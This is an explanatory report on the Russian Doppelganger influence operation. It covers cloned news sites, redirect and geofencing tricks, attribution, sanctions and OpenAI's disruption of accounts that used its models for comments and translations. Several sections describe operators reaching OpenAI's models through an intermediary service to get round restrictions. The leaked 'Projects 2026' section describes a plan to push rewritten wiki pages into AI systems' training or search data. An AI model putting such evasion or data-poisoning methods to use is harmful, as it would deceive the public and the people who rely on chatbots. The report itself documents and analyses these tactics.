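# Doppelganger: the Russian influence operation that used OpenAI's models

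## What is Doppelganger, and how does it work?

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that copies the websites of Western news outlets, fills the copies with false articles and uses social media to steer readers to them. An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics, and hiding who is behind it is essential. Readers of a forged *Spiegel* page think a German newsroom wrote the text, whereas visitors to the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, can easily learn who pays for it.

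The operation has run since 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its main aim is to weaken foreign support for Ukraine. Western governments say that the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company founded by Ilya Gambashidze, runs it for the Russian presidential administration. They have sanctioned the SDA and a second Russian company, Structura, led by Nikolai Tupikin. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that people working for the operation had been using its models.

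### The exposure of September 2022

In August 2022, the German news site T-Online and then the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* were the first to report on parts of the campaign. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that investigates disinformation aimed at the European Union, began working from their reports on 30 August, with the Swedish foundation Qurium as its technical partner. EU DisinfoLab studied the false content, and Qurium traced the domains and servers, which it describes in *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*.

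Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) named the operation in *Doppelganger*, published on 27 September. They identified more than 50 web addresses imitating at least 17 outlets, including *Bild*, *The Guardian*, the Italian agency ANSA, the French daily *20 Minutes* and the agency RBC-Ukraine. On these sites they found traces of about 80 false items dating from May onward.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published its own investigation on the same day. *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China* (Nimmo and Torrey, 2022) reports over 60 forged sites. Meta had removed 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 Facebook Pages, 29 Instagram accounts and one group. Its investigators considered this the largest and most complex Russian operation they had disrupted since the invasion.

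### The path of one false article

In early July 2022 the operators published a story whose spread is unusually well recorded. It accused Ukraine of staging the murder of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops had occupied that spring. Russian forces carried out those killings, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has documented them, according to The Record's *France accuses Russians of impersonating French government and media to spread disinformation*.

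On 7 July the operators registered a web address that combined the Guardian's name with an unfamiliar ending, and built a copy of the newspaper's site there. They added their own text and picture, alongside the photograph of a real Guardian journalist and the time stamp of an article that journalist had published the same day. Links to the paper's live ticker and front page worked. Some other links were dead, and the banner that asks readers to support the Guardian was missing, but the copy would have fooled a casual reader. Publishers have little defence against this, because no newspaper can buy its name under all 1,589 possible web address endings that Alaphilippe and colleagues counted.

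On the same day, the Bucha story appeared in Italian on a forged ANSA site and in German on a forged *Spiegel* site. It also ran in six languages on RRN, short for Recent Reliable News, which is the operation's own brand rather than a forgery. RRN started in the spring of 2022 as Reliable Russian News and soon changed its name without explanation. Russian diplomatic missions in five countries, including Malaysia and Sweden, shared links to the site on their Facebook pages. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an archive that the group has kept adding to, describes RRN as the store of content for most of the operation. French authorities call the whole campaign RRN for much the same reason.

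The operators restricted access to the forged pages to make them harder to report. The false text appeared only at the full address of a particular article, and anyone who typed in just the domain was sent to the genuine newspaper's site. The operators also used geofencing, which showed German forgeries only to visitors whose internet addresses were in Germany. Everyone else saw "Old Sultan", a tale by the Brothers Grimm. Qurium traced both functions to Keitaro, a commercial tracking program from a company registered in Estonia. The company replied that its licence forbids such use and that it deactivates accounts when it receives evidence of a violation.

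Once Meta started blocking the forged sites, the operators also used redirects to get around the blocks. A post or advert could link to a new address that Meta had not yet blocked, which would forward the reader to the clone. In the second half of September 2022, while Meta was blocking the sites, the operators registered well over a hundred new addresses, many of them misspelled German words such as "warhheit" for *Wahrheit* (truth). By August 2024 Meta had published more than 6,000 technical indicators of the operation, such as web addresses, and 96 per cent of them concerned redirect domains, according to EU DisinfoLab. Blocking these addresses one at a time does little more than make the operators register replacements.

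Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) reports that the servers behind Doppelganger were in the largest data centres in Europe, not in Russia, and were hosted by newly created Russian providers. *Inside Doppelganger* (2024), an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, follows a forged *Spiegel* article about military aid to Ukraine. It distinguishes the firms that presumably devise and distribute the stories from the little-noticed companies that keep the technology running.

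The operators used Facebook Pages to spread links to the forged articles. On 11 July, a Page whose logo was a Gothic "F" in the style of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* shared the forged Guardian article. Four days later, a Page named "Public Opinion" shared the German version with a picture that read "End the game with Ukraine". The operators created such Pages in batches, used them briefly and abandoned them. Many had names that followed a fixed pattern, like "Physically zjc3" or "Splendid lc8".

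Fake personal accounts also spread links by pasting them into the comments under popular Pages. Their profile pictures probably came from generative adversarial networks, an early type of AI image generator, and an unusual number of the accounts claimed to belong to Netflix employees. A single account would typically post the same link up to a dozen times, with a different remark each time. Some of the posts they commented on were relevant, such as a news report on energy prices, but one account replied to a "Good morning" from the German Page of the wrestling company WWE with a comment about arms deliveries.

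The operators also spent about $105,000 on Facebook and Instagram adverts, mostly in dollars and euros. *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that some adverts were paid for in Hungarian forints as well, based on the nearly 1,000 of the network's 2,366 accounts, Pages and groups that the lab's researchers could examine. Advertising made up for a lack of followers, since only about 4,000 accounts followed any of the 703 Pages. Facebook classed only a small part of the adverts as political, so the rest never entered its public advert archive.

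Nimmo and Torrey found the forgeries careful but their promotion crude, and described the operation as an attempted "smash-and-grab". Automated systems had removed most of the accounts, Pages and adverts before Meta's investigation began, and the operation's own accounts made the overwhelming majority of the shares. Meta has an obvious interest in saying that its defences worked, but Alaphilippe and colleagues, who used public data and criticised Facebook's advert checks, similarly judged the operation sophisticated but unsuccessful. Most of the likes they saw were fake and paid for by the operators. One real user responded to a Page's post by thanking it and joking that it had earned a bonus of 800 rubles.

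### What the articles say, and to whom

The early stories had two themes. One was that Ukraine is a failed state, corrupt and full of Nazis, and not worth the billions that Europeans spend on it. The other was that sanctions against Russia have backfired, and that Germans will soon go without gas, bread, butter and beer. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online, later described four themes, listed in the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Russian disinformation* (2024): that sanctions fail and hurt Europeans most, that the West hates Russians, that Ukrainian forces commit atrocities under neo-Nazi leaders, and that refugees from Ukraine harm the countries that take them in.

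The approach was often indirect. A forged *Spiegel* item covered German breweries' struggles with rising energy and grain prices, and only the video's closing caption demanded an end to sanctions. Other material was close to parody. A fake *Süddeutsche* article followed a Munich family that moved to Siberia and liked it so much that they applied for citizenship.

The operators fabricated evidence when they had none. In July 2022 they used a forged RBC-Ukraine site to ask visitors whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Within two weeks they published a forged *Bild* article and video claiming that 68 per cent of Ukrainian respondents wanted to live in Russia. Qurium later inspected the code of two subsequent polls on a *Bild* clone and found that the results, which added up to 95 per cent, had been written into the page before anybody voted.

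Germany was the main target from early on. In the first weeks the operators spread their forgeries fairly evenly across Germany, Britain, Latvia, Italy, France and Ukraine. From 16 July 2022 they set up at least 40 more, all of them German. They later added other countries, including the United States, Israel and Poland. Bavarian intelligence obtained data from two of the operation's servers covering May 2023 to July 2024, which show about 2,250 campaigns each for Germany and France, 1,339 for Ukraine and 1,024 for the United States. The operators also moved beyond newspapers and forged the sites of NATO, the German interior ministry and the French foreign ministry, where they announced invented measures such as a tax to pay for Ukraine.

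### How investigators reached the two companies

In September 2022, nobody had publicly named a culprit. Alaphilippe and colleagues had several clues. A single actor ran the forged domains and had bought some of them through a Russian registrar. The videos came from computers set up in Russian, and the clock on one computer matched the time zone of Irkutsk in Siberia. The name of a video project file contained a common abbreviation for Moscow. A careful impostor could plant each of these clues, as the team acknowledged. It declined to make a formal attribution and did not rule out a false flag, an operation by someone else made to look Russian.

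Meta went further on 15 December, when Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) updated their September announcement, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, to say that the company's investigations had linked the network to Structura, an information technology firm, and the SDA, a marketing and political consulting firm. Meta repeated the finding in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022). Neither text explains how Meta established the link. The company probably relied on data that outsiders cannot see, such as login records and payment details, but readers had to trust its finding without seeing the evidence.

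VIGINUM published its report in June 2023, after more than a year of monitoring. Using open sources, it found 355 web addresses that imitated media outlets. Four of them copied *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *Le Parisien* and *20 Minutes*, and the operators used these channels to publish at least 58 articles. The agency traced the campaign to Russian individuals, to companies and to "state entities or entities affiliated to the Russian state", according to *France accuses Russia of faking websites to sow confusion and disinformation*, an Associated Press story reprinted by IMI, a Ukrainian media institute. The French foreign ministry added that Russian embassies and cultural centres had actively helped spread the material.

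The ministry's later summary refers only to "several Russian companies", but according to EU DisinfoLab, the VIGINUM report confirmed Meta's attribution to the SDA and Structura. Two investigations using different kinds of data had identified the same firms, which is better evidence than either alone, but the findings were not independent because VIGINUM knew Meta's conclusion when it wrote its report. Internal SDA documents and a US court filing provided much firmer proof in 2024. The operation continued, and DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), a study by an internet security company, treats the current network as a new iteration of the SDA's work that has operated without a break since 2022.

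### Where Doppelganger ends

Several other Russian operations work in similar ways, and press reports often merge them. An episode in Paris shows why they are hard to tell apart. In autumn 2023, shortly after the Hamas attack on Israel, blue Stars of David appeared on walls in the city. VIGINUM found 1,095 automated accounts on X that had made 2,589 posts about the graffiti. It tied them to RRN with high confidence because one of their main activities was sending readers to RRN's sites. The accounts had posted photographs of the stars on 28 October, two days before the first authentic post, so somebody in the network evidently had early access to the pictures. That does not establish who ordered the painting, and in 2024 Meta described a separate network whose members claimed that Russian intelligence had hired them to take part.

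Matriochka and Overload are the operations closest to Doppelganger. Matriochka spreads fake videos in the style of real media through layers of social media accounts. Overload, which EU DisinfoLab describes as a continuation of Matriochka, targets journalists. According to Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections*, Overload's operators swamp reporters, researchers and fact-checkers with requests to verify false stories, to use up their time. EU DisinfoLab lists both as side-operations of the wider campaign, but says their operational ties to Doppelganger are unresolved.

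Storm-1516 is less closely related to Doppelganger. VIGINUM counted 77 campaigns by this group since 2023, including some during the French general election of June 2024, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). Its suspected organisers are also different from Doppelganger's. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that an alleged officer of Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, has financed and coordinated Storm-1516 from the start. VIGINUM corroborated the man's links to the group but could not confirm that he was directly involved.

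Doppelganger's fake accounts and redirects have added to the confusion by also carrying material from other pro-Russian outlets, and even genuine opinion pieces by Western authors. These shared channels don't prove that a single headquarters runs everything, because a distribution network can serve several clients, and operations with the same enemy will repeat the same themes without a common order. On the efforts in and around Doppelganger, EU DisinfoLab warns that "no verifiable elements suggest all these efforts are centrally coordinated", and advises caution about reports that claim otherwise.

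## What did its operators do with OpenAI's models, and who saw the results?

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five influence operations, including Doppelganger, over the previous three months. The others were Bad Grammar, a previously unknown Russian operation on Telegram; Spamouflage, a Chinese network that attacks critics of the Chinese government; the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian publisher of articles against Israel and the United States; and Zero Zeno, OpenAI's nickname for the work of the Israeli campaign firm STOIC.

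OpenAI published a summary, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), and a 39-page report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). The report's only named author is Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator who had earlier co-written Meta's announcement about Doppelganger's forged sites. OpenAI also put the Doppelganger chapter online separately as a case study, *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024). That page is dated 1 May but mentions a check from 20 May, so the date must be wrong or a placeholder for the month.

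OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts, which it linked to "people acting on behalf of" Doppelganger. It did not name the SDA or Structura, or say how many accounts it banned. The public evidence for the link is that texts from these accounts appeared on websites that other investigators had already attributed to Doppelganger, or in posts that led to those websites.

Outsiders had suspected for some months that the operators were using generative AI. In December 2023 the security company Recorded Future published *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network "Doppelgänger"*, which concluded that AI had probably written articles for Election Watch, a fake news site about American politics. ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, gave one article a score of 66 per cent. Because such detectors are unreliable, the analysts also read the articles. They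 found vague titles such as "Futile Efforts", frequent use of "moreover" and "furthermore", and final paragraphs that began "In conclusion". The site also lacked the strong slant of Doppelganger's other outlets.

None of this is strong evidence, since many people write that way. OpenAI could judge much better because it could compare its models' output with what appeared online. Its report confirmed that Doppelganger used generative AI, but did not mention Election Watch.

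### The four clusters

The clusters worked in different ways, and OpenAI thought this consistent with an operation made up of separate teams.

The first cluster wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish and posted them on X and 9GAG, a meme-sharing site. A typical comment was that Russia is an important economic partner for Europe, that Western leaders who criticise it have lost touch with their voters, or that Ukraine is weak, corrupt and close to defeat.

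This cluster accessed the models through an intermediary service linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, and the service existed to help people there get around that restriction. OpenAI thinks the operators probably also used the service to avoid detection. OpenAI cut off the service's access to its API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the models. This would also have affected the service's other Russian customers.

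The second cluster used the models to translate articles from Russian into English and French. The Russian texts seem to have been original compositions that the models translated but did not write. Many of the translations appeared on RRN, the operation's own news brand. The cluster also generated short comments to promote its articles on social media.

A third cluster worked only in French. It used the models to write, proofread and correct articles for franceeteu.today, a Doppelganger site.

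The fourth cluster worked in German. It used the models to turn material from grenzezank.com into short posts for a Facebook Page and a Facebook Group, both named after the site. Grenzezank, roughly "border quarrel", is one of at least 16 German-language portals that the operators invented instead of copying from a real outlet, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany Targeted by the Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign "Doppelgänger"* (2024). The site went online in late July 2023. By early 2024, each portal typically published three articles every weekday, one on Saturday and none on Sunday. The portals had published 12,970 articles by 25 May 2024, or about one every 50 minutes.

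The German report, dated 5 June, adds that the operators used generative AI to keep up this pace. It cites OpenAI's report of the week before for this claim, so it is not an independent finding. OpenAI had described AI-written Facebook posts based on Grenzezank's articles, but had not said that its models wrote the articles.

OpenAI's summary also lists headlines among the things Doppelganger's operators generated, without assigning them to a cluster.

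Doppelganger's operators used OpenAI's models almost entirely for routine language work. OpenAI distinguishes operators who wanted better texts from those who wanted more of them, and puts Doppelganger in both groups because it corrected grammatical errors and also generated "dozens of short comments" in a range of languages. Dozens is a small number for this operation. The German Federal Foreign Office counted more than 1.8 million automated posts in German alone, from over 50,000 fake accounts on X, between mid-December 2023 and the end of January 2024.

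The two figures are compatible because many accounts can post the same comment. Recorded Future had seen the operation's accounts reuse replies this way in late 2023. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of Doppelganger's output came from OpenAI's models, and it would be wrong to assume that a language model wrote each of those 1.8 million posts.

### What the operators made without the models

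The memes, videos and links that accompanied the comments do not seem to have come from OpenAI's models. The operators had copied some of the memes from elsewhere on the internet, and a few looked years old. All five operations in the report mixed AI text with more traditional material.

The operators sometimes asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, but the models refused. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's newest image generator at the time, had safeguards against requests that named a public figure. OpenAI reasonably presents this as an example of safety design hindering propagandists, but the obstacle was small. The German Federal Foreign Office found that the campaign was running Facebook adverts with cartoons and caricatures attacking Ukraine and the West, so its operators evidently had another way to get them.

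### How 9GAG's users responded

In one example of what readers saw from the first cluster, a 9GAG account that regularly posted the campaign's material shared a comment about Ukraine and the US border that OpenAI's models had written. The attached video was a collage of news footage about Gaza, apparently chosen by mistake. The operators posted it in 9GAG's "Motor Vehicles" channel, which was also an odd choice.

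The first three accounts to comment were created in late April 2024 and had never posted, upvoted or commented on anything except this campaign's material. Three other accounts, which were between one and ten years old and had been active on many subjects, then called them out as fakes. The post finished with 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes.

The campaign's 9GAG accounts typically had pictures of celebrities or cats and posted in channels for pets, sports, humour and dating advice. In each thread, three to five accomplices would reply with something like "hahaha" or "lol". OpenAI reports that typical posts received 5 to 10 upvotes, mostly from accounts that also posted for the campaign, and 15 to 200 downvotes.

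Real people saw the comments and disliked them. The fake replies probably made things worse, since many users pointed to them when complaining of "bots". Good grammar helped little when a post about Ukraine came with a video about Gaza and appeared in a channel about cars.

### A thousand shares and no likes

On X, typical posts had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. One of the posts OpenAI examined had three replies, all of which called it a fake.

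People who share a post because they agree with it often like it too, and a post that reaches a large audience usually gets at least a few replies. A post is very unlikely to get a thousand real shares without a single like. OpenAI concluded from this gap that the sharing was probably inauthentic.

A study from earlier in 2024 offers a likely explanation of how the figures arose. Alethea's *Writing with Invisible Ink*, the work of a company that investigates online manipulation, describes 5,314 accounts on X that it uncovered in February and March and connected to Doppelganger. A small group of accounts wrote the posts. In the first batch of 2,129 accounts, only 258 had published anything original on their own profiles. The rest were amplifiers, and worked as follows:

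1. A "poster" account publishes a comment, often with a link to one of the operation's sites.
2. An amplifier account finds a conversation that a real user has started about something else.
3. It replies there with a quote of the first post and adds no words of its own.
4. The real user gets a notification and may open the post.

Alethea called the technique "invisible ink" because an amplifier's reply has no text for an investigator to search for. The technique would also produce the pattern that OpenAI saw. Each quotation adds to the original post's share count, but the replies appear in strangers' conversations, so the original has none. Most of the amplifiers also never liked anything. Alethea found that the operation's accounts had used the technique to share posts thousands of times and attracted little response from real users.

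Other investigators saw the same division of labour. The German Federal Foreign Office distinguishes accounts that post content from accounts that amplify it. *Doppelgänger*, a study of the campaign in Germany by the security company SentinelOne, concludes that the network was probably inflating its reposts and views.

Shares from such accounts bring few new readers. A repost normally shows a message to the sharer's followers, but most of the accounts that Recorded Future examined had no followers or almost none. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) describes a later example from January 2025, in which an account posing as an Israeli questioned the ceasefire with Hamas and linked to a forged page of the news site Walla. The post had over a thousand reposts and around 8,000 views, fewer than eight per repost. Some of those views may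 have come from the network itself.

The operation also lost readers through its links. The accounts on X usually posted only once or twice each, using unrelated web addresses, such as "solarpanelfor.sale", that redirected to Doppelganger's sites. The operators also seem to have set up the geofencing wrongly, because some English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors with French IP addresses. One AI-written comment calling for dialogue instead of political violence led to a page on the German edition of RRN that a reader in Germany could not have opened on 20 May.

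### Why OpenAI rated the activity Category 2

OpenAI rated the reach of each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had devised before he joined the company. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, he set out to compare operations while they are still running, using evidence that anyone can observe. The scale is based on how many platforms carry the material and how many communities it reaches. A community means people who get their news or entertainment from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

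Nimmo later explained the six categories with examples in a collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022):

- **Category One:** the material stays in one community on one platform. An example is a set of Twitter bots that only repost one another.
- **Category Two:** the material is on several platforms but doesn't spread beyond the community where the operators posted it, or it reaches several communities on a single platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, placed forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, and real users mostly ignored them.
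- **Category Three:** several communities share the material on several platforms. Spamouflage got this far in late 2020, when influencers in places including Hong Kong and Venezuela picked up its posts.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media repeat the material uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* illustrated a story about Starbucks with two tweets from Russian troll accounts.
- **Category Five:** celebrities or politicians amplify it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, did so in 2019 when he presented trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked.
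- **Category Six:** the operation has a direct effect on policy or events, or poses a credible risk of one. Pakistan once summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an Indian influence operation had organised.

OpenAI put the Doppelganger activity in Category 2 because the operators posted on several platforms but their content had not spread beyond its initial audience on any of them. None of the other four operations was rated higher. Bad Grammar, which stayed on Telegram, was in Category 1.

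Nimmo's Category 2 rating seems right, although he was applying his own scale on behalf of the company whose models the operators had used. The 9GAG posts are the hardest to rate because they appeared in channels about cars, pets and sport, and the downvotes show that people there saw them. But Nimmo's definition of Category 3 requires communities to share the material, not just see it, and 9GAG's users were voting it down. There is also no sign that real people shared it on X.

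The rating covers only the activity connected with OpenAI's models, not everything Doppelganger has done since 2022. Some of its Facebook adverts, for instance, reached over 100,000 German users in a day, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. OpenAI also cannot see what people do with other companies' models, or with open models they run on their own computers. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* raised this doubt on the day of the announcement, and Nimmo answered, "What you have is what we've got so far."

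A low rating can also change quickly. Secondary Infektion spent years in Category 2 before Corbyn held up its documents weeks before a general election. In an interview carried by KQED, Nimmo said that AI gives propagandists more text and better translations but does not solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a credible way. He also warned that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out when nobody is watching.

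Later evidence supports the scale's emphasis on outside amplifiers. In October 2026, OpenAI banned more Russian and Iranian accounts and compared the campaigns they were used for. Campaigns that placed false stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

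The scale is less suitable for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that it misses campaigns whose fake personas build relationships or settle into a community, and proposes a framework that would count them. The criticism is reasonable, and such campaigns may become more common as AI makes it easier to keep up a conversation. But it has little bearing on the posts of May 2024, because accounts that posted once or twice with a link to a solar panel address weren't building relationships and needed strangers to click.

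## Did sanctions and account bans stop the agency behind it?

The SDA was still drawing up new projects in early 2026, despite the sanctions and account bans. It had been under EU sanctions for ten months and US sanctions for ten weeks when OpenAI banned the four clusters of accounts in May 2024. Since then, Britain has also sanctioned it, the US has seized some of the operation's web addresses, and the agency's internal files have leaked twice.

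### The measures, from July 2023 to November 2026

The EU acted first, in July 2023, when it sanctioned the SDA, Structura and some of the people running them under measures it had introduced over the war in Ukraine. According to EU DisinfoLab, the sanctions froze their assets and banned EU citizens and companies from making funds available to them. The individuals are also barred from entering or travelling through the EU.

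The United States followed on 20 March 2024, when it sanctioned the SDA, Structura, Gambashidze and Tupikin under Executive Order 14024. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024), the two companies had acted for the Russian government by running over 60 sites that imitated news organisations, and the two men led the companies. The sanctions block any property they have in the US and any company in which they own half or more, and generally bar Americans from dealing with them, including by providing goods or services. The Treasury says the aim of sanctions is "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in ...", which is a fair standard for judging them.

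OpenAI's report mentions neither the SDA nor the sanctions. The connection between the banned accounts and the sanctioned companies depends on Meta, VIGINUM and the governments that had attributed Doppelganger to those companies. The operation continued after the US designation. Some of the 9GAG accounts that OpenAI caught promoting the AI-written posts dated from late April 2024, about five weeks later.

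In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* that it was seizing 32 of the operation's web domains for violations of money laundering and trademark law. In the supporting affidavit, an FBI agent alleged that the SDA, Structura and a third organisation, ANO Dialog, worked under the direction and control of the Russian presidential administration. The affidavit named Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, and listed influencing the 2024 US presidential election among the operation's aims. The same day, the Treasury sanctioned ten more people and two more entities over Russian efforts to influence that election.

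Losing 32 web addresses can't have hurt the operators much, since they had once registered more than a hundred in two weeks. The affidavit was more damaging because it drew on minutes Gambashidze had taken, which meant the case against the Kremlin no longer depended on Meta's unexplained finding.

Britain sanctioned the SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog, Gambashidze, Tupikin and the SDA project director Andrey Perla on 28 October 2024. In *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors*, the UK government accused the SDA of running at least 120 forged sites and of trying to incite protests in half a dozen European countries that year. The sanctions impose an asset freeze, restrictions on trust and internet services and, for individuals such as Gambashidze, a travel ban, according to a notice from the British Virgin Islands' financial regulator (BVI Financial Services Commission, 2024).

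In July 2025 the US went on to sanction a supplier, Aeza Group, which had provided Doppelganger with "bulletproof" hosting, meaning it kept customers online regardless of complaints. Britain also sanctioned Aeza that November.

On 11 May 2026 Britain sanctioned 49 of the SDA's ordinary staff, including writers, translators and video makers, according to the UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions*. That brought the number of SDA employees on the British list to 63, not counting Gambashidze, Tupikin and Perla.

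The EU did the same on 16 November 2026, when it listed 24 SDA employees. They were among the 30 people and two entities in the Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026), where FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference. The Brussels Times reports in *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026) that the EU said they had helped to develop and run what the agency called its "European counter-campaign" and "Ukrainian counter-campaign". According to The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, the Council also alleged that the SDA's major operations abroad need Kiriyenko's approval and that Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration, helps to oversee the daily work.

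Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 SDA employees whom the EU sanctioned (Martin 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). The EU also listed the SDA a second time, under a regime that covers operations against the EU rather than the war in Ukraine. The immediate effects are similar, but the new regime also allows the EU to ban transactions involving physical infrastructure, such as servers and network equipment.

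### What carried on

That extra power addresses a gap, because the operation kept using European infrastructure after the first EU listing. In July 2024, a year after that listing, Qurium and CORRECTIV described the part that Aeza and several European companies played in keeping Doppelganger online. In November 2024 they reported that the operators were using Kehr, a service that redirects traffic to get links past the platforms' moderators. The SDA did not need to appear as a customer of any of these companies. A data centre that rents machines to a small hosting firm may not know who is using them, so a sanctions list that names only the SDA is little help to it.

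Activity did not collapse either. The two servers that Bavarian intelligence examined handled 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, and most of that period came after the EU listing. In January 2025, more than 100 German-language Doppelganger accounts became active on the social network Bluesky and replied to real users' posts, according to Alliance4Europe, a non-profit that works against disinformation. Similar posts appeared in English, Polish, French and Turkish. Doppelganger also interfered in Poland's 2025 election, according to two reports by the same group and its partners.

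Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) still describes Doppelganger as the most persistent covert Russian operation the company tracks. Its high-volume adverts continued to target France and Germany, and reached Hungary before the election there. By 2026 the people behind it had also started smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States, with different tactics in each.

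Leaked files suggest that some of the work had moved offline. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen of them, which the Estonian newsroom Delfi obtained. One is a report on "Operation Pig's Head", in which six operatives left severed pig heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. The report includes photographs of the heads taken before the attack. A Serbian court had already convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. Other files concern green paint on Paris synagogues, and hundreds of German cars whose exhaust pipes somebody filled with foam to make the Greens look responsible.

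It is harder to say whether the SDA planned these attacks. Many of the files have no clear author, and the chats come from a server that Kremlin officials also used. The person who reported the vandalism to Zakharova called himself "Edward Bernays", after the pioneer of public relations. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, the research group gnidaproject says it thinks he is probably connected to the GRU. The group also found that Zakharova had passed on reports about false stories that it attributes to Storm-1516. One Kremlin official was apparently following both operations, so EU DisinfoLab's caution about central coordination needs some qualification.

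### Project 2026

The most ambitious plans are in *Projects 2026*, a leaked file available in English on the blog of Khodorkovsky, an exiled critic of the Kremlin. It lists eight projects. One is a fake think tank with sites in four languages, each of which would publish 50 reworked reports from respected institutes a month. Others would track the accounts of 10,000 opinion leaders and inject 2,000 messages a month into social media, or produce 540 short videos a month for France.

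Two of the projects, for Germany and Armenia, are "self-populating knowledge bases". These are essentially copies of Wikipedia that the agency controls, and the plan for them works like this:

1. Copy a very large number of reference pages. The German database already held over 200,000 and the Armenian one over 50,000.
2. Rewrite 100 articles a month on each site.
3. Push the rewritten articles up the search rankings through "behavioral factors", which probably means simulated visits and clicks.
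4. "Train" six AI platforms on the rewritten articles, with a target of 500 a month.

At 100 articles a month, the editors would alter about 0.6 per cent of the German pages in a year. Anyone who opened a few pages at random would almost certainly find ordinary encyclopedia text, and the untouched pages would make the altered ones look trustworthy. The file does not explain how the pages would reach chatbots. Outsiders can't train a company's model directly, so the agency presumably hoped that chatbots would find its pages when they searched the web, or that AI companies would collect them as training data.

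Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reviewed 73 leaked files for Bloomberg, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Most carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers told the reporters they believed the files were genuine because the content and style resembled SDA documents that had come out in 2024. The reporters also checked 42 websites that appear in leaked screenshots of a content management system, and historical domain name records confirmed that all 42 had existed. Almost all were on the same Russian IP address, which also appears in the files, and a forger would have found that match hard to fake.

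These checks make it very likely that the files are real. They do not show that the agency met its targets or that any chatbot repeated its material, and an agency that depends on Kremlin contracts has good reason to promise a lot. The Armenian plan looks careless. Its metadata gives a date of 14 April 2026, and the agency promised 5,000 daily visitors within three months, but Armenia voted on 7 June, before the three months were up. Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, registered in January, but the hosting provider had recently suspended all of them. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom the agency wanted to remove, won decisively.

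### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another ban, announced on 25 August 2026. The banned accounts very likely originated in Russia. Their users reached ChatGPT through VPNs, wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to remove any sign that the author was Russian. They mostly wanted social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel.

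IBI looked like a think tank, with research articles, hundreds of supposed experts and a "sovereignty index" that ranked nearly 200 countries. Šlerka (2026) notes in *International Burke Institute* that the United States came first and Russia fourth, but the accompanying reports were hostile to Western governments. One on France accused President Macron of selling off the country in parts.

OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong name. A paper by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the three is Kate Hooper, so somebody had probably confused the two women. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the site changed the name to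 Hooper's after OpenAI's report. It also identifies listed experts who had died before IBI existed, and a George Washington University professor who said she had no connection with it.

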